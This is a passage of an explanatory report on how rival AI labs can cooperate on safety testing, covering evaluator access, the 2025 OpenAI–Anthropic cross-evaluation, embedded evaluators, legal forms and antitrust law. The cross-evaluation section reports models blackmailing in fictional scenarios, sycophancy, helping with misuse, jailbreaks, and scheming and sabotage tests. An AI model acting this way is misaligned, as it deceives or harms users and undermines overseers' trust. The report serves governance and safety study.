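Visitors working under supervision on the owner's premises use the owner's equipment to examine checkpoints, training data and internal documents, and they can question the owner's engineers. They might discover that training rewards a model for hiding its mistakes, which would be hard to establish only from its answers. The owner can stop visitors from copying files but not from remembering what they read. The owner also has to provide offices and staff time, and the visitors may have to work without their own tools.

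A secure computing environment can hide each side's inputs from the other. The owner supplies an encrypted model and the tester supplies encrypted questions. Protected hardware then runs a program that both have approved and releases only an agreed result, such as a score. This prevents the tester from copying the model and the owner from training it to pass the test. The method suits a fixed test better than open-ended research, where the partners would have to approve another program for each new question. It also takes specialised engineering, and both sides have to trust the hardware.

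Labs may have to build some kind of secure-access system anyway. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI, an AI-auditing organisation, that gives auditors secure access to non-public information. From 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits. A lab that has built such a system for its auditors could probably adapt it for a partner more cheaply than it could build a new one.

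Finally, the owner can hand over the weights. The recipient can then retrain the model, study its internals and remove its safeguards on its own computers. This permits the widest range of experiments, but only a contract and the recipient's security protect the model. The owner can never be sure of getting every copy back.

Training methods, however, can be more valuable to protect than weights. Weights lose value when a better model comes out, while a training method can improve every later model. A rival's engineer who spends a month reading training code on the owner's premises might therefore gain more than one who receives the weights of an old model.

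### What did OpenAI and Anthropic let each other test?

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models through public APIs, and each relaxed some of its filters for the other. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results. OpenAI (2025) published its own results on the same day.

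Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. It found no model "egregiously misaligned", but all behaved worryingly in some simulations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most willing to help with serious misuse, such as planning a terrorist attack, and a simple request was usually enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Given the chance to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario, o3 did so in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%.

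OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers. On tests for scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best.

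The exercise covered no unreleased models, and GPT-5 came out too late to be included. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's tools did not work well with its API. Nor could Anthropic run tests that depend on a model's private reasoning text. OpenAI seems to have had more access to such text, since its report quotes passages of Claude Opus 4's reasoning.

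The results were also harder to interpret because each company was testing models it knew less well than its own. Anthropic had built its main testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all conversations. In a separate test of sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to software that did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns. OpenAI had a similar problem in one test, where it reused prompts designed to defeat its own models. Claude may have resisted them partly for that reason.

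The exercise is good evidence that rivals can find each other's weaknesses without shared ownership, but weak evidence that access limits protect secrets, because an ordinary customer could have had most of the same access. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run, while Anthropic described a substantial logistical effort and expected such close coordination to remain a small part of its testing.

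A year later, the two labs were negotiating a binding agreement with similar limits, but they had not concluded it when Rai (2026) reported on the talks in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. Under the proposed deal, each lab would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the other's data from the tests. Saving a rival's answers for training would therefore breach the agreement, but the rival could hardly check that the tester had deleted them. Deletion would also make it harder to re-examine a disputed result.

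### Evaluators inside the labs

Both labs have given independent evaluators much deeper access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving "employee-like access" in October to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly object to them as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

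SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has more limited access. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic will consider expanding SecureBio's access afterwards. METR also started with less access. Anthropic gave METR drafts of the report and other material for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a year before providing offices for METR's staff. These arrangements resemble a staged deal, in which partners share more as their relationship develops.

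OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication. One of the four evaluators, Apollo Research, tests whether models secretly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months.

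| Evaluator | Task | Access | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Similar to an employee's | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review one chapter of a risk report | Narrow | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Check whether models subvert their alignment or controls | Code, training data and queries to checkpoints | Only for agreed claims, models and periods |
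| METR at OpenAI | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | By agreement | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers | OpenAI approves each in advance |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse models during training | "Deep access", without a public definition | Few public details |

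The terms of Apollo's work at OpenAI show how a host can control information even after letting evaluators in. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest names.

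If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system failed, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the agreements, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

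Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further, objecting that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of this criticism. They give Apollo a right to describe what it could not see, which is useful to readers but does not give Apollo access to the missing material.

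### Is an evaluator safer than a rival?

OpenAI has let outside groups test early checkpoints since GPT-4, but its exercise with Anthropic covered only public models. The difference makes sense because a rival could use a stolen training method in its next model, while a nonprofit evaluator such as METR, which doesn't sell models, gains less from what it sees. The distinction is less clear for a company such as Goodfire, which might use what it learns to improve its own analysis platform.

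An evaluator that works with several labs also has more future business to lose if it leaks a secret. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all given METR access, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Suppose an evaluator values each of three such relationships at 10. If leaking one lab's secret would end all three, the evaluator would lose 30, compared with 10 if it worked only with that lab.

But an evaluator with several hosts can carry secrets between them. Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly for this reason, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Clubic also reports that the METR team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with the company. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which confines information to a small group inside METR. These rules make leaks less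 likely, but they still depend on people keeping secrets.

Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Shares are meant to give joint venture partners a common interest, but that interest would give an evaluator a reason to avoid criticizing the company. An evaluator with $10 million of a lab's shares would lose $500,000 if its critical report reduced their price by 5%. Access limits are therefore the better safeguard for independent evaluation, even where equity would deter leaks more strongly.

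METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although labs give it free use of their models. It still needs the labs' permission to work, so a lab could punish criticism by inviting someone else next time. Some evidence suggests that this risk has not silenced METR. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR deeper access later that year.

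A rival has some advantages as a tester. It knows from its own models what tends to go wrong, and it may have unpublished tests. OpenAI found it useful that Anthropic tested some unusual situations outside OpenAI's priorities. Rivals can also offer each other equal access, so each risks losing something if it treats the other unfairly. These advantages matter most for testing finished models, where the rival does not need to see how its competitor trained them.

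### What can access limits not prevent?

Even under tight access controls, a rival that tests an unreleased model may learn that a difficult capability is achievable and redirect its own research, without saving any answers. Query limits help against distillation, but a few answers may be enough to reveal a breakthrough.

Tighter limits also rule out some of the most useful safety research. Researchers have to train a model with a new method to find out whether it makes the model more honest, and they need to see a model's internal calculations to study how it represents a lie. They can do both on the owner's premises without taking the weights away, but they will learn a good deal about the owner's methods.

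Technical limits on access protect the owner, not its visitors. If a design choice makes a model harder to monitor, an evaluator who cannot see the architecture may miss the danger. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it, but it makes that decision itself. Limits also don't prevent hold-up by the host. A joint venture with its own models and computers would reduce both problems, although its parents could still withhold their newest technology.

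Access rules also do nothing about free riding. A partner may run all the tests it promised but put little thought into them. OpenAI warns that standard testing software can understate a model's abilities if it leaves out features that help the model with the task. A lazy tester could use such software, find no problems and report that the model is safe.

Equity does not fully prevent free riding either, because a partner gets back only its share of the value its extra effort adds. A safety project that gives its results away may have no profits to divide, so equity in it would give partners even less incentive to contribute.

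| Hazard | Can access limits replace equity? |
|---|---|
| A partner copies weights, code or data | Mostly, if the work can stay on the owner's systems |
| A partner learns methods or skills | Only by keeping its researchers away from them |
| A partner contributes poor work | No |
| The owner hides problems | No, and limits can make this easier |
| The owner threatens to withdraw access | No |

Access limits and a contract can probably replace equity for incident reports and tests of public models, because a partner has little to gain by cheating. In joint research on unreleased models, access limits are more useful alongside equity or another hostage. In the earlier example, a partner with a one-fifth share needed to post a hostage of 14. If access limits halved both its gain from cheating and the damage to the project, the partner would gain 15 by cheating and lose 8 on its shares, so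 a hostage of 7 would be enough.

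## What legal forms could a jointly owned AI safety research body take?

Labs that want a hostage as well as limits on access have to decide what each will put at risk. They can own shares in a company but not in a nonprofit, which is a common form for safety work. This comparison uses American law because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies.

### Five possible forms

| | Who owns and controls it | Residual claim | How a member leaves | Who owns the results | US tax in outline |
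|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability company | Members own it and run it or appoint managers | Yes | By sale or buyout, as the agreement allows | Usually the company, which licenses members | Members pay tax on their shares of the profit |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders own it and elect the board | Yes | By selling shares | Usually the company | The company pays tax on profits, and shareholders may owe tax on dividends |
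| Charitable nonprofit | Nobody owns it; a board controls it, and members may elect the board | No | By resigning, with nothing to sell | The nonprofit, for the public's benefit | Mostly exempt; donors can usually deduct gifts |
| Trade association | Nobody owns it; members elect the board | None while it operates | By resigning | The association or its members | Mostly exempt; members can usually deduct dues as a business cost |
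| Consortium hosted by a foundation | The host holds the money; participants direct the work | No | By giving notice or not renewing | Often the contributors, under an open licence | Depends on the host |

An LLC is the closest of these to an ordinary equity joint venture. Its members can write almost any rule into the operating agreement, such as a larger share of the profits for a lab that contributes more computing power. The tax rules also suit a body that will lose money for years, since members can generally deduct their shares of the losses from other income.

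A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a benefit to society. In Delaware, its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects. Anthropic has this form, and so does OpenAI's for-profit company. But only shareholders can sue the directors for failing to balance these interests, and they generally need to own at least 2% of the shares. If the labs owned all the shares, the public would depend on the labs to enforce the public benefit.

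A charitable nonprofit cannot pass its profits to insiders, and when it closes, its remaining assets must go to another charitable or public purpose. Its research qualifies most easily for tax exemption if anyone can use the results on equal terms. Routine testing of commercial products does not count as scientific research. Testing for public safety can qualify for exemption separately, but donors cannot deduct gifts to a body that exists for that purpose.

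A charity that gets nearly all its money from a few labs may also count as a private foundation, which faces strict rules on dealing with its main donors. For example, it generally could not rent chips from one of those labs, but the lab could lend them for free.

A trade association has to serve a whole line of business, not just provide services to particular members. It cannot distribute profits while it operates, but its rules may let members divide what remains when it closes, because tax law does not require it to leave its assets to charity.

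In a hosted consortium, the labs sign a pooling contract and an existing foundation handles the money and administration. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar in December 2025, when both contributed software standards to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. A hosted consortium gives the partners a neutral manager without the cost of founding a company, but the host has no authority over engineers who still work for the labs.

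### What can a nonprofit's members lose?

A member of a nonprofit has no shares that could lose value, so *sL* in the deterrence condition falls to zero, except for the value of any use the member would have made of the research. In the earlier example, a hostage of 14 was enough to deter the partner with a one-fifth share. In a nonprofit, the hostage would have to cover that partner's whole gain of 30.

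The available safeguards are dues, votes, contributed assets and expulsion. Dues make every member pay its share of the costs, but they do not ensure that it sends good researchers. A member that loses its vote loses its influence over the research agenda. This loss matters more if the body also sets standards its members must follow.

A contributed asset is often a weaker hostage than it looks. If a lab gives a charity $50 million of chips, it cannot get them back however it behaves, so the gift deters cheating only if the lab still uses the chips and would lose that use by cheating. A $50 million deposit that an escrow agent returns after five years of honest membership would be a true hostage, but someone would have to decide whether the lab had been honest.

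Expulsion deters a lab only if the research it would lose is worth more than its dues. Suppose a lab pays $10 million a year in dues and receives research worth $40 million, $25 million of which the body publishes. An expelled lab would lose the other $15 million but save its dues, so expulsion would cost it only $5 million a year. If the body published everything, expulsion would save the lab $10 million a year. Publishing results helps a charity qualify for tax exemption, but it also weakens the threat of expulsion, which is the charity's main sanction.

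The members of a charity or trade association may govern it together, but they don't jointly own it, and its assets belong to the organisation. The labs could jointly own some of the results, for instance by registering patents in all their names. That would give them little protection from each other, since under American law each co-owner can normally use and license a patent without asking the others or sharing the income.

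Even real ownership may deter little cheating, because shares deter only cheating that lowers the value of what the company owns. Suppose five labs own equal shares of an LLC with $500 million of chips and little else. Each lab has a claim worth $100 million that it would not have in a charity. If one lab takes a partner's training method, the resale value of the chips doesn't fall, so its claim is still worth $100 million. The labs could agree that a lab that cheats must sell its shares at a discount, but then they would again have to prove the cheating.

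### SEMATECH and the Frontier Model Forum

Fourteen American chip makers founded SEMATECH, a nonprofit research consortium in Austin, Texas, in 1987, when they were losing sales to Japanese competitors. The Department of Defense paid about half of the consortium's budget of roughly $200 million a year. Members paid 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. They also lent it engineers, who made up more than half of its technical staff and usually stayed six months to two and a half years.

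SEMATECH's members were reluctant to show rivals their own manufacturing processes, so the consortium came to focus on improving the equipment they all bought from suppliers. Members handled the risk of rivals appropriating their knowledge by narrowing the work, as Oxley and Sampson argued partners can. Three members had left by 1993. As a funder, the government also monitored SEMATECH and had its own interest in the results. A body funded only by labs would lack such a monitor.

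Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a trade association, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The Forum also runs a fund of more than $10 million that pays outside researchers to study AI safety. Rival labs can evidently use a trade association to share information and fund research, but the Forum's members have not used it to set up a shared laboratory.

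### The planned standards body

The idea for a new body came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three labs began talks before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination in September.

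Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The labs had wanted federal oversight, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. They then decided to go ahead without the government. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have launched SAFA or announced its legal form.

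SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and certify auditors. It would also define how labs should carry out safety commitments they have already made, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The working group had not settled the membership rules, and it did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models. It also had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

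The labs' model for SAFA is FINRA, the private nonprofit that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine a firm or bar it from the industry because federal law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join, and a federal agency oversees FINRA. Without similar legal backing, SAFA could expel a lab but could not stop it from selling its AI models.

Expulsion would harm a member more if customers or insurers required SAFA's approval. *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, from antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp's newsletter The Monopoly Problem (2026), notes that insurers sometimes refuse to cover products that do not meet approved standards.

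### What does American antitrust law allow?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, without asking whether the agreement did any good. They judge most others under the rule of reason, by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge a qualifying research venture under the rule of reason. If the partners also notify the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, someone who wins an antitrust case against the venture can recover only actual damages, plus interest and costs, instead of the usual triple damages. The act does not make the partners immune from antitrust suits, and the government can still sue.

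Much shared safety work could qualify. Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, but excludes agreements to restrict output. It would therefore not protect a joint promise to pause the development of new models. The act also excludes exchanges of information about prices, costs or marketing unless the research reasonably requires them.

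The act generally does not protect a rule that stops members from doing other research, unless the rule is reasonably necessary to stop a partner from misappropriating what others contributed. Labs could probably use this exception to keep an engineer who has seen a rival's unreleased model away from similar work for a few months. A five-year ban on competing research would be much harder to justify.

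A 2004 amendment gives standards bodies similar protection if they follow open and balanced procedures, but it does not protect the companies that take part. A body that three labs control might struggle to qualify, and even if it did, the labs could still face triple damages for their part in its standards.

In 2000, the DOJ and FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which included "safety zones" for arrangements the agencies would not normally challenge. Joint research could qualify if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were out of date. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

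The agencies began a public inquiry into new guidance in February 2026. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and do not seem to have issued a replacement by late November. The acting head of the DOJ's Antitrust Division left in June, and the Senate had not confirmed a successor when Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) came out on 24 November.

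Labs can also ask the DOJ for a business review letter, which states how it views a specific plan. *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return* (Phelan, Folio and Worth, 2026) reports that the DOJ has resumed issuing these letters. A letter would be most useful for a clearly defined project, such as joint tests of two unreleased models.

### Does legal uncertainty discourage cooperation?

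Felstead argues that labs may avoid cooperation that a court would eventually allow, because an investigation would cost them money and damage their reputations. He suggests this fear may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models on each other. That is possible, but the labs also had good commercial reasons to keep their unreleased models from a competitor. A change in the law would therefore remove only one of the obstacles to joint research.

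He proposes that Congress let labs agree to restrict output when they can link the restriction to a specific danger, subject to time limits and review. He also proposes an antitrust exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on the exemption for cyber threat information in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That act might already cover some reports of attacks on models, but it has an expiry date, so labs would have to check that the exemption is still in force.

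The opposing concern is that companies will use safety as a cover for collusion. In 1969 the US government accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. The case is an uncomfortable precedent for AI labs because the carmakers' programme also had a public purpose and involved sharing patents.

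Standards can also keep competitors out. The Monopoly Problem describes the *Allied Tube* case, in which makers of steel electrical conduit organised votes within a fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its code. In the *Hydrolevel* case, false statements by competitors led an engineering society to disapprove a rival's valve. The newsletter nevertheless argues that a properly run standards organisation is better than a bare agreement to slow innovation, because profit-seeking competitors cannot be trusted to choose the best level of innovation.

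Such suspicions have already shaped the debate about AI. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a "ruse". Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports.

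Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many thought guidance would help. One contributor warned against letting agencies weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, citing a 1978 decision in which the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a defence for professional engineers' ban on competitive bidding.

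These objections are strongest against agreements to slow development and standards that exclude competitors. They are much weaker against research, such as work on detecting escaped agents, if each lab remains free to decide what to build and when to release it. If a single organisation did both kinds of work, suspicions about the slowdown could extend to the research, so there is a case for keeping them apart.

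### What do the European rules require?

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, unless their benefits are large enough and reach consumers. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts some joint research from the ban. To qualify, partners that compete with each other must have a combined market share of no more than 25%. All partners must have full access to the final results, and the agreement must not limit output or stop them from doing independent research in unrelated fields.

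Three leading labs together could easily exceed 25% of the market. They would then have to judge for themselves whether their project's benefits justified any restriction, and they could be wrong. The access rule may also weaken a hostage, because a contract that cut a departing lab off from the joint results might not qualify for the automatic exemption.

A joint venture can also need approval under the EU's merger rules if it will operate as a lasting, independent business and its parents are large enough. A research company that works only for its parents usually does not count as such a business, so Article 101 is the main concern. The European Commission has recently overhauled its merger guidelines, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), but such a research venture would seldom be assessed under them.

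The Commission looks more favourably on standard-setting bodies that are open to all competitors, transparent and voluntary, and that offer access to the standard on fair terms. SAFA could struggle to meet these conditions if only a few labs write its rules. Europe's top antitrust enforcer says competition in AI mitigates risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In the same report, a senior American official wants to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem.

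### Does equity or a contract carry more legal risk?

Under American antitrust law, the choice between a jointly owned company and a contract matters less than what the labs agree to do. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act defines "joint venture" to include a contract between firms, so a pooling contract can get the same protection as a jointly owned company. Competitors also can't escape the Sherman Act by founding a company. In 2010 the Supreme Court held that American football teams were still acting as separate businesses when they licensed their trademarks through a company they jointly owned.

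State enforcers take a similar position. The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia told the federal agencies that a venture's form should not determine how closely they examine it, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*. They also opposed exceptions for particular industries. An exemption that exists only in federal guidance would not bind the states, so labs could satisfy the DOJ and still face a state lawsuit.

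Equity adds some legal work. Founding a large LLC or public benefit corporation may require a merger filing in the United States, whereas founding a tax-exempt nonprofit generally does not. Shared ownership also puts rivals on the same board, where they may see plans and costs that they don't need to share for the research. The labs can reduce this risk by appointing independent directors and limiting the information the board receives, but each lab would then learn less about whether its partners are cheating.
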